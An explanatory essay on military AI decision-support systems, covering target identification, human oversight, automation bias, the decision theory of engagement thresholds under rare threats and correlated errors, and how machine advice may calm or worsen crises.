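# Decision support and trust in machine advice for autonomous military systems under uncertainty

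## What decision-support systems do and where they can go wrong

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Armed forces use such software to identify what a radar or camera has detected, rank possible targets and suggest what to do about them. Some of the people who receive this advice also supervise uncrewed systems, which are vehicles or weapons that an operator steers remotely or that act partly on their own.

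Decision-support systems are older than modern AI. In the late 1950s the United States began to run its continental air defence through a network called SAGE. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, SAGE took in reports from radars around the edge of the country, tracked aircraft and showed operators which defences could reach them. The operators then gave the order. Current systems draw on far more data, and many use machine learning (software that picks up patterns from examples) to label what they find. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions: taking in data of many kinds, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common store of knowledge, and exchanging data with older systems. Under the second function, an air defender would receive a report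 of airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units able to intercept them. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use mainly for targeting.

Some decision-support systems make no recommendations. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a display that combines many sensor feeds into one picture for a commander. What the display shows can still change what the commander does.

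### One contact, from sensor to action

In late February 2024 the crew of the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at a drone they could not identify. It was an American MQ-9 Reaper, and neither missile hit it. The drone's transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded challenge, was off. The crew had asked nearby allies about the drone before firing, according to Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024). The allies could not identify it, and it belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation, according to The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*.

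The decision to fire at an unknown drone near a ship comes after a series of steps, starting with sensor readings. Radar gives the drone's bearing, range and altitude, and repeated readings give its course and speed. Other equipment may pick up the drone's own radar or radio signals, and the ship sends out a coded challenge.

Software then works out which of these reports come from the same object and merges those into a single track. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes this merging in Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, where it happens before an operator selects a weapon. If the software merges two objects into one, or attaches an old report to a new contact, the mistake carries into every later step.

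The next steps are classification, which determines what kind of object it is, and identification, which determines whose it is. A correct reply to the coded challenge is good evidence that the object is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, as the Reaper case showed. The system may then rank the drone against other contacts and recommend a response, such as a warning, jamming or a missile. Before the ship acts, an officer compares the recommendation with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire, and approves, changes or rejects it.

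Bath (2024) divides a warship's combat system into parts that detect, control and engage, and puts both identification and the decision to fire under "control". *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), by Johnson, Green and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the process more finely, into 28 functions. The order to attack is the 22nd. Decision support can be used in nearly any of the 21 functions before it, most obviously in fusion, classification and recommendation. It can also be used after approval, since some systems automatically send the order to the firing unit once a person has agreed. Johnson and colleagues add that the inputs to a function can be uncertain and that the function itself can increase the uncertainty.

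All this may have to happen quickly. Phillips, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gives the example of a missile flying at three times the speed of sound from 100 nautical miles away. It arrives in about three minutes, and in that time the crew must track it, identify it, judge the threat, decide whether to engage and choose a weapon. A propeller drone leaves more time, but the crew cannot be sure how much time it has until it knows what the contact is.

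### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classifies robotic weapons by the degree of human involvement in their use of force. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets without any human input. Legal writers still use this vocabulary, and DiNapoli (2026) concedes in *The End of the Loop* that it is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes. Strictly speaking, a decision-support system belongs only in the first category, because it gives advice and a person must act before the advice affects the drone.

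In practice, the line between systems that advise and systems that act is blurred. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Aegis and the Patriot air-defence system have been able since the 1980s to engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically when their operators activate that mode. The same system can therefore advise at one time and fire unless stopped at another. People who talk about "the loop" also seldom specify which one, a complaint that the Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* makes in its teaching material. An officer may be in the loop for the decision to fire on a drone but have had no part in labelling it hostile. Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the software has already framed the choice by the time a person enters. They also point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover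 software that only recommends.

The lines between supporting a decision and making it are blurred most by the volume of decisions. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that US Army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. One person approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people splitting the work evenly would have 72 seconds per decision, enough to look at an image but hardly enough to call an ally and wait for the answer. In a GZERO Media item (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes a targeting process so fast that the ability to cross-check is weakening, even though commanders still make the final call.

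Human approval can become a formality that provides no control. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is limited enough, whatever its formal category. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who *favours* lethal autonomous robots, for the view that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". The number of people in the chain is therefore a poor measure of control, and a better one is whether they would have stopped a wrong recommendation.

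Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security, but argues that the person should sometimes keep out of the way. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they do and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example is fair, but it applies only partly to the unknown drone. A launch follows known physics under conditions that engineers can reproduce and test, but they can't test a stranger's intent in flying a drone the same way.

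### Two errors and a wider danger

A crew facing an unknown drone can make two kinds of error. An accidental engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the force did not mean to attack, such as a civilian or an ally. The frigate Hessen avoided one only because the two missiles it fired failed. A missed engagement is the failure to act against a real threat. That danger was equally real in the Red Sea, where the Hessen soon afterwards shot down two drones launched by Houthi forces. If a crew's information stays the same, greater readiness to fire reduces missed engagements but increases accidental ones. Advice helps most when it improves the information, because that can reduce both kinds of error.

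Inadvertent escalation occurs when people's actions make a conflict wider or more violent in ways they did not intend or foresee. It can follow from a deliberate engagement as well as an accidental one. On 3 February 2026, an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone that was approaching the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. According to a US Central Command account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the drone approached aggressively with "unclear intent" and kept coming despite measures to calm the situation. The pilot hit the intended target, but the Washington Examiner's *Iranian drone flying ‘aggressively’ shot down by US F-35 in Arabian Sea* (2026) described the incident as a possible opening for unintended escalation because it was the first military engagement between the two countries in that period of tension. A decision-support system could identify every contact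 correctly and still recommend an act that starts a wider fight.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes of advice

How much advice helps depends on what people do with it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account, separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. Beliefs about a system influence trust, and trust influences the intention to use the system, but whether a person acts on that intention also depends on workload, time pressure and confidence in their own skill. An officer who distrusts a classifier may follow it anyway because a drone is a minute away and no other information is available, while one who trusts it may have no time to consult it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence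 of what a crew will do.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. They also consider the *resolution* of trust, which is how finely a user's trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance barely changes the user's trust. *Specificity* is whether the user trusts a particular function, or trusts the machine at a particular moment, rather than trusting the machine as a whole. Trust that is calibrated in this fuller sense rises and falls with the system's reliability in the situation at hand. This matters for the ship because a classifier might be excellent on large aircraft in clear weather and poor on small drones in haze. An officer whose opinion of it is accurate on average would still trust it too much when it classifies small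 drones in haze.

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes. What each one costs depends on what the advice was:

| Advice about the drone | Truth | Crew follows the advice | Crew rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (right) | Hostile | Threat engaged | Missed engagement |
| Not hostile (right) | Friendly or civilian | Fire withheld | Accidental engagement |
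| Hostile (wrong) | Friendly or civilian | Accidental engagement | Fire withheld |
| Not hostile, or no alert (wrong) | Hostile | Missed engagement | Threat engaged |

Automation bias is following machine advice that is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. It falls in the "follows" column of the last two rows. Lee and See illustrate the failure to act with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Kahn's definition is a little narrower, since she stresses over-reliance even despite contradictory evidence. A crew that follows a wrong label when it has no other information has made an error, but it is not obvious that the crew was biased.

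Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct advice *because* a machine gave it, and it falls in the "rejects" column of the first two rows. Lee and See discuss the broader habit of rejecting capable automation, which they call disuse, and mention paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers. Experimenters often overcount aversion by including every rejection of correct advice, whatever the reason. For example, an officer might overrule a correct "hostile" label because someone on the radio has claimed the drone as his own. That would be a serious mistake, but it wouldn't come from a dislike of machines.

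A good overall score also does not show that people are using advice well. If a system classifies 100 contacts as hostile or not and is right about 90 of them, an officer who follows every recommendation makes ten errors. A more sceptical colleague who rejects twenty recommendations, including all ten wrong ones, also makes ten errors, because the other ten were right. If all errors are equally serious, rejecting advice reduces the total only when more than half of the rejected recommendations were wrong. That is hard to achieve with a very reliable system, and the officer does not know at the time which recommendations are wrong.

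### What neither the machine nor the person knows

Several different gaps in knowledge lie behind wrong advice, and they call for different remedies.

Sensors are noisy. A small drone near the sea surface can be hard to distinguish from clutter, and a poor image is consistent with more than one label. Better equipment or a few more seconds of observation may help.

The records that decision-support systems rely on can be out of date or incomplete. A ship's picture of friendly aircraft depends on what other units have reported, so it may omit a drone on another unit's mission. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Different commands struggle to keep these consistent, and an out-of-date version could lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. Fixing this requires tedious administrative work on the data, which Mikolic-Torreira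 and Probasco consider a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

Opponents also try to deceive these systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list feeding false sensor data to a system in use and adding corrupted examples to its training data. For example, a hostile drone might imitate a civilian signal. Averaging more readings does not correct false sensor data, because an adversary can make the readings agree.

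A decision-support system may be used in conditions unlike those in the data it was built on. This is called distribution shift, and it happens, for example, when engineers train an image classifier on European winters and soldiers then use it to look for tanks in a desert. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and that tools to warn operators of such failures automatically are generally still lacking.

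Intent is the hardest thing to judge. A US Navy training text reproduced by Integrated Publishing gives the example of an approaching aircraft whose radar switches from searching to tracking a single target. The switch indicates an imminent missile launch and, under the rules in force, counts as hostile intent. A drone without such a radar doesn't give this sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts predictions based on physical laws with predictions about people, and holds that no amount of data can fully remove the uncertainty from the question "What will the enemy do?" Software can project where the drone will be in two minutes, but the drone's operator may not yet have decided what to do with it.

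The person approving the recommendation often shares these gaps, because the person and the system rely on the same radar and the same records. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The Hessen's crew sought an independent check by asking their allies, but that check failed.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether decision support reduces these dangers. Theory shows when it makes sense to act on uncertain advice, provided the theory's assumptions hold. Tests of the machines measure how often they are right and whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of a single change in the advice or the display, but the participants are usually in no danger. Wargames add an opponent and a crisis, but not real consequences. Accident inquiries and the record of systems used in war cover real weapons and deaths, but there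 are few cases and armed forces keep much of the detail secret.

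## The decision theory of acting on uncertain advice

Suppose a crew has to choose now between firing at a contact and holding fire, with no more information on the way. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_a the cost of an accidental engagement and C_m the cost of a missed one. Firing is a mistake only if the contact is not hostile, so its expected cost (the cost of the error multiplied by its probability) is (1 − p) × C_a. Holding fire is a mistake only if the contact is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

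(1 − p) × C_a < p × C_m,

which rearranges to

p > C_a / (C_a + C_m).

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold, the probability of hostility above which using force has a lower expected loss than holding fire. The formula is standard in machine learning, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits it to Elkan. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 20/21, or about 0.95, if an accidental engagement is 20 times as bad as a missed one. Because only the ratio of the losses matters, someone has to decide how many missed engagements they would accept to avoid one accidental engagement, but they don't have to put an absolute value on a life.

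The rule works only if p is a real probability. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that a threshold computed from the severity of each type of error is optimal only if the classifier's confidence is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. A crew can easily make the mistake of using a classifier's accuracy as p.

### What an alarm means when threats are rare

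Suppose 10 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. The base rate, the share of contacts that are hostile before any sensor evidence is counted, is then 1%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both hostile and non-hostile contacts will, on average, raise an alarm for 9.5 of the 10 hostile contacts and 49.5 of the other 990. Of these 59 alarms, 9.5 are real, so a contact that sets off an alarm is hostile with probability 0.16. If the threshold for firing is 0.95, the crew should not fire.

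Further checks can change the probability that a contact is hostile. The odds of hostility start at 10 to 990. A hostile contact is 19 times as likely as a non-hostile one to set off an alarm (95% against 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds by 19 if the checks are independent. This means that an error by one check makes an error by another no more likely, given whether the contact is hostile. A second independent alarm raises the probability to 0.78 and a third to 0.99. If the third check finds nothing, it cancels one alarm and the probability drops back to 0.16.

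The table compares four rules for the same 1,000 contacts. A missed engagement costs one unit and an accidental engagement costs 20.

| Rule | Hostile contacts engaged (of 10) | Other contacts engaged (of 990) | Chance that an engaged contact is hostile | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Fire on one alarm | 9.5 | 49.5 | 0.16 | 990.5 |
| Fire if two independent checks agree | 9.0 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 50.5 |
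| Fire if three independent checks agree | 8.6 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 3.9 |

Firing on two alarms is worse than never firing, even though most of the contacts engaged are hostile. For a crew that must decide immediately, one or two checks have no value because no result would justify firing. Three checks together save about six units. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in medicine. In its hypothetical example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which is too low to start treatment. Two independent flags raise that chance to 83.1%.

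Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot air-defence system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each missile and each sortie counts as one contact, three independent alarms from the imaginary classifier would give a probability of only 0.60, and a fourth would raise it above 0.95.

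### Three confirmations from one record

Now suppose that the three checks are not independent. The classifier raises its alarms from a database that wrongly lists some friendly drones as enemy ones. A second program uses the same database, as does the headquarters analyst whom the crew calls for confirmation. The three agree on all 59 alarms. The number of hostile contacts among the 59 is still 9.5, so the probability that a contact is hostile is 0.16 after the third confirmation, the same as after the first.

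An officer who treats the three as independent sources will believe the probability is 0.99 and fire. Firing every time would mean engaging about 50 contacts that are not hostile. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and cite experiments in which people made it.

Most real cases fall between full independence and plain copying. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with error rates e₁ and e₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

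chance that both err = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they are not. Gorbett and colleagues also found an average correlation of about 0.25 between pairs of language models judging whether statements were true. If the errors of the first two checks on the 1,000 contacts were correlated to that degree, the second alarm would raise the probability to 0.39, compared with 0.78 if the errors were independent.

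Buying the second checker from a different supplier may not help much. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false statements that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

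These figures come from language models answering questions, so they do not apply to radar or image classifiers. The need to trace each confirmation back to its sensor or record does apply, because two programs reading the same radar track will both be wrong whenever the track is, whereas a camera and a radar usually fail for different reasons.

### Moving the line between false alarms and misses

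So far the classifier has given only a yes or a no, but most classifiers compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a set level. Signal detection theory describes the effect of moving that level. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains the theory with examples such as reading angry faces.

Hostile contacts tend to score higher than non-hostile ones, but the two ranges overlap. Any contact that scores above a chosen level, called the criterion, counts as hostile. A hostile contact above the criterion is a correct detection, and one below it is a miss. A non-hostile contact above the criterion is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, whereas better information moves the two ranges apart.

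This example assumes that the scores of the hostile and non-hostile contacts among the 1,000 follow bell curves of equal width. If the crew raises the criterion until only one non-hostile contact in 1,000 sets off an alarm, it can expect about one false alarm instead of 49.5, but 4.2 missed hostile contacts instead of 0.5. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the setting with the lowest expected loss is even stricter. It nearly eliminates false alarms but misses seven or eight of the ten hostile contacts, for an expected loss of 8.2 units. The expected loss is 10 units if the crew never fires and 3.9 if it uses three independent checks. When threats are this rare, finding another source of evidence helps much more than fine-tuning the crew's readiness to fire.

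The theory describes the trade-offs, but people must choose among them. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) gives the example of a commander assessing a radar targeting algorithm. The commander needs to know how likely the algorithm is to direct fire when enemy aircraft are present and when they are not. Any choice of criterion involves a value judgement, because a false alarm might mean shooting down one of the commander's own pilots.

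### Waiting for another look

The engagement threshold applies to a choice between firing now and not firing at all. Crews can often also hold fire and look again.

If a contact has set off two independent alarms, p is 0.78, which is below the threshold for firing. The crew would hold fire anyway, so waiting for a third check requires little beyond attention. If there is time to make the check and act on it, the expected loss falls from 0.78 to 0.25 times the loss from a missed engagement.

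Above the engagement threshold, delay is risky because a hostile contact may strike first. After three alarms p is 0.99, and firing at once has an expected loss of 0.28 of a missed engagement. Suppose the crew could get a fourth independent check and would hold fire if that check found nothing. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance that a hostile contact strikes during the wait is below about 24%. A crew can therefore be well past the threshold and still have good reason to wait. If a missile is seconds away, the chance of being hit first is close to 1 and the crew should fire. A fourth check that only reread the same record would add no information, so it would give the crew no reason to wait.

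Uncrewed systems can make waiting less risky. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 study for the Center for Naval Analyses, recommends "tactical patience", which includes letting an uncrewed vehicle move closer to find out whether a threat is real. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* presents this as a way of putting the risk on the machine instead of on civilians or friendly troops. In the model, C_m is small if the worst outcome is the loss of a vehicle with nobody aboard, which raises the threshold and makes delay less harmful. The argument is good for a drone scouting alone but weaker for one defending a ship, because a missed engagement could then kill members of the crew.

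### When a person and a machine beat either alone

The person who approves the advice can serve as one of the independent checks. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. They start with pairs that accept any answer on which both members agree. Such a pair beats both members if and only if each member is wrong more often than right in the disagreements where the final decision goes against it. So the two must make different errors, and there must be some way to tell which one to believe when they disagree.

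The base rate is sometimes enough to settle a disagreement between two advisers. Suppose an officer is also right about 95% of the 1,000 contacts, with errors independent of the classifier's. The two will disagree on about 95 contacts, and "not hostile" will be the right answer for 94 of them because hostile contacts are so rare. Treating a contact as hostile only when both classify it that way produces 3.5 errors, against 50 for either alone. Treating it as hostile when either does produces about 97. Requiring both to agree is the two-check rule from the table. Although it is more accurate than either member alone, it is not good enough to justify opening fire, because with errors weighted 20 to 1 it does more harm than never firing.

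In other cases the person has to judge which answer to believe, and people often fail. Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical datasets, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then decided. In three datasets, doctors and machine together did better than either alone. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors on average, and doctors who stuck to their own view against it were right no more than half the time. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap. The largest gain, 9%, came from seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays, which is very little evidence. The doctors also all made their own diagnosis first, whereas an officer who sees the machine's label first may never form an independent view.

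Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that when the errors of a person and a machine are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for the threshold applies only to people and machines that are barely better than guessing, so it cannot be used for a classifier that is 95% accurate. The result also does not cover discussion that produces a new answer. The paper cites a review of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

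A crew using new software in an unfamiliar region also does not know how good the software is there. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in that position can still be sure of gaining from the advice. This gain is fairly easy to guarantee if the machine's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's. If the errors overlap, the machine has to be better, or the person worse, in proportion to the overlap. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of human forecasters and language models did overlap, and that telling the models to look for what others had missed reduced the overlap without reliably removing it. Amin and colleagues add that when a weak system draws on much of the same evidence as the person, someone who counts that evidence twice may decide worse than with no advice.

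Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concludes that last-minute human overrides are a poor safeguard. He asks why an operator under stress, with no more information than the system has, should be expected to correct it. On the theory above, he is right about that operator, but his argument does not apply to an officer who has just heard an ally say over the radio that the drone is theirs, because that officer has information the classifier lacks.

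### A fixed error rate over more decisions

The three-check rule leads to about one accidental engagement in 8,000 contacts. The chance of at least one is 12% over 1,000 contacts and 71% over 10,000. US Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour. At that rate, with the same mix of contacts, the rule would produce about three accidental engagements a day, and firing on two independent alarms would produce between two and three an hour. If the number of decisions grows tenfold, a tenfold improvement in accuracy only keeps the number of accidents steady.

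The Defense Science Board argued that even a very unlikely Patriot failure could be expected to happen somewhere, because with 41,000 flights and some 60 Patriot units, there may have been millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft. Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three crew members died.

A higher count of mistakes does not prove that the software is worse than what it replaced, because people working through the same contacts more slowly might have made even more. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same contacts. Whether the force should be making so many decisions is a separate question.

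A system with a low average error rate can also be wrong often about one kind of object. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The number of buses it hits depends on how many it encounters. Trumbull suggests using the weapon at night, when children are unlikely to be aboard, and keeping it 500 feet from schools, which would reduce the expected harm without improving the classifier.

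### Disputed costs, unknown base rates and an opponent who can change both

The most disputed numbers in the model are the costs. C_a has to cover harms as different as the loss of an allied drone and the deaths of at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls, in the mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Lawfare blames on flawed target selection. C_m might be one damaged vehicle or a ship with everyone aboard. Reasonable people can differ over the ratio of the two costs by a factor of a hundred, and the decision to fire depends on that ratio. An officer who thinks a missed engagement is more than about five times as bad as an accidental one would fire on a single alarm, even though the contact has an 84% chance of being harmless.

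Under the law of war, commanders cannot make that choice by calculation alone. The US Defense Department's manual, revised in 2023, requires them to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt welcomes the presumption but rejects a single fixed level of certainty for every attack. He argues that commanders may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, but less when the risk to civilians is greater. This matches the formula, in which the threshold falls as C_m increases and rises as C_a increases. But the formula would also allow an attack on something that is probably civilian if C_m were high enough, and a commander bound by the presumption would have great difficulty defending such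 an attack. *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) puts targeting decisions into formulae but cautions against treating them as mechanical calculations.

Santoro wants doctrine to settle the balance between the two errors in advance, because operators under pressure will not settle it consistently. That is persuasive for the relative weight of the two errors, which depends on policy and could be set separately for, say, a suspected missile and an unidentified aircraft near an airline route. It is much less persuasive for the base rate of real threats, which can change within days. The Brookings article recounts that the US Army sent its Patriot units to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, but found the sky full of friendly aircraft. Operators therefore had reason to double-check alarms that would have justified quick action under the expected conditions.

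Often nobody knows the base rate even roughly. In the worked example, each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 19, so a crew that overestimates the odds of hostility by a factor of 19 has in effect counted an alarm that never sounded. The same evidence can also mean different things in different places, so figures measured in one place may be badly wrong in another. Software might treat digging by a road as a sign of a bomb, but Just Security points out that road crews in some countries dig at night because it is cooler.

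An opponent can also learn how the system works and alter its inputs. Flying attack drones along civilian routes makes hostile and innocent contacts look alike, so each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack. Placing weapons among civilians raises C_a, and attacking in large numbers makes waiting more dangerous. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that if enemy fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, a system might begin to treat all of them as legitimate targets. The enemy would then have caused more accidental engagements without touching the software. An opponent can also exploit correlation neglect by planting one false report in a database that three systems share, which the crew will then receive as three confirmations.

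## Arguments that machine advice calms or worsens a crisis

The engagement threshold rests on the assumption that a contact is either hostile or harmless, whatever the crew does. In a crisis between two armed states, the other side reacts, so even a correct recommendation can start a fight, and a mistaken one can have no consequences. Any argument that decision support makes inadvertent escalation more or less likely therefore depends on a chain of causes that includes the opponent's actions as well as the crew's. Hardly anyone has tested a whole chain. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, James Johnson (2023) concedes that his own pessimistic case is mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

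### Whether saved time goes into thinking or acting

Software may detect and analyse a threat sooner, giving leaders more time before they must respond. A hasty attack becomes less likely because they can use the extra minutes to check the warning, consult an ally or telephone the opponent.

Earlier machine warnings can calm a crisis only if they are reliable enough that leaders don't spend the extra minutes on false alarms. The deadline for responding must also stay the same, and collecting the warnings must not frighten the opponent. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology in crises, points out that an opponent who discovers a stealthy surveillance system inside its territory might be unable to tell it from an attack.

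Johnson grants that AI tools appear to give commanders more time to deliberate, but he expects them to quicken the pace of war and shorten the time for decisions. Suppose leaders have ten minutes between the first warning and the last moment to respond. If analysis takes six minutes, they have four left to deliberate. Software that cuts the analysis to one minute leaves them nine. But if the opponent then buys similar software and can attack sooner, the ten minutes might shrink to four. Leaders would then have only three minutes to deliberate, one fewer than before either side bought the software. Neither side could safely give up its software alone, because the old six-minute analysis would no longer fit in the time available.

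The time available for a decision can also shrink without pressure from an opponent. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that a recommendation presented as a high-confidence assessment can make disagreement look reckless and delay look incompetent. It cites the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across the services, as a doctrine that makes speed a goal in itself.

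Chinese planners appear to have similar ambitions. War on the Rocks describes the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as explicitly seeking to use algorithms to speed up its cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This is a Western account, and an army that wants to decide faster in battle may still want to decide slowly in a crisis. But American planners who believe it have a reason to hurry. Chinese planners can find the same reason in American speeches. In 2023, for example, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, praised AI for accelerating commanders' decisions.

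The best evidence against this pessimistic chain of events comes from a workshop described in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024). Experts on technology and the region worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The assistant slowed decisions because its advice had to be weighed and its output authenticated. Doubt about fakes slowed them further. The group considered a false video of Taiwan's president under arrest, which leaders would have to check while the public demanded a tougher response, and they might expose the fake too late to calm that demand.

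So advice can slow a decision, although delay can be harmful if the opponent keeps the initiative. The effect may not last. These experts were meeting an imaginary tool for the first time, and a staff that had used a real one every day for three years would probably ask fewer questions. A headquarters could settle much of the dispute by recording when a warning arrives, when the analysis is finished and when the commander gives an order. If new software lengthens the interval between analysis and order, rather than just making the order come earlier, leaders are using the saved time to think.

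### Mistakes, and how the other side interprets them

Better identification should mean fewer attacks on the wrong object, and so fewer incidents that another state feels it must respond to. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that proponents promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the law of war. Drawing on Israel's experience, an article in the legal journal JUSTICE argues that nobody can dismiss this possibility until there are data against it.

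The chain holds only if accuracy improves faster than the number of decisions grows. Accuracy also has to improve for the objects that matter most in a crisis, such as airliners and neutral countries' ships, which are rare in most training data. Software must also remove more mistakes than it adds. US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Finally, better identification helps only where misidentification is the problem, and the Americans who shot down the Iranian drone near the Abraham Lincoln knew it was Iranian.

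When a mistake happens, the victim has to guess whether anyone intended it. Chivvis and Kavanagh build on the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that people tend to see others' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are. They expect confidence in AI to strengthen this tendency, because a government that thinks its rival's system is highly accurate will assume that the system did what its owners wanted. In one version of their scenario, intelligence indicated that China had taken people out of part of its decision-making. The experts could no longer tell whether a person or a machine was behind each Chinese move, and they found China's intentions very hard to interpret. Johnson adds that a state in a crisis often needs to show both resolve and that it will hold fire for now, and that such a delicate signal is easily lost when both sides act at machine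 speed.

Decision support complicates this problem because a person approved the strike. An opponent who concludes that somebody ordered it is correct, but cannot see that the order was based on a wrong label.

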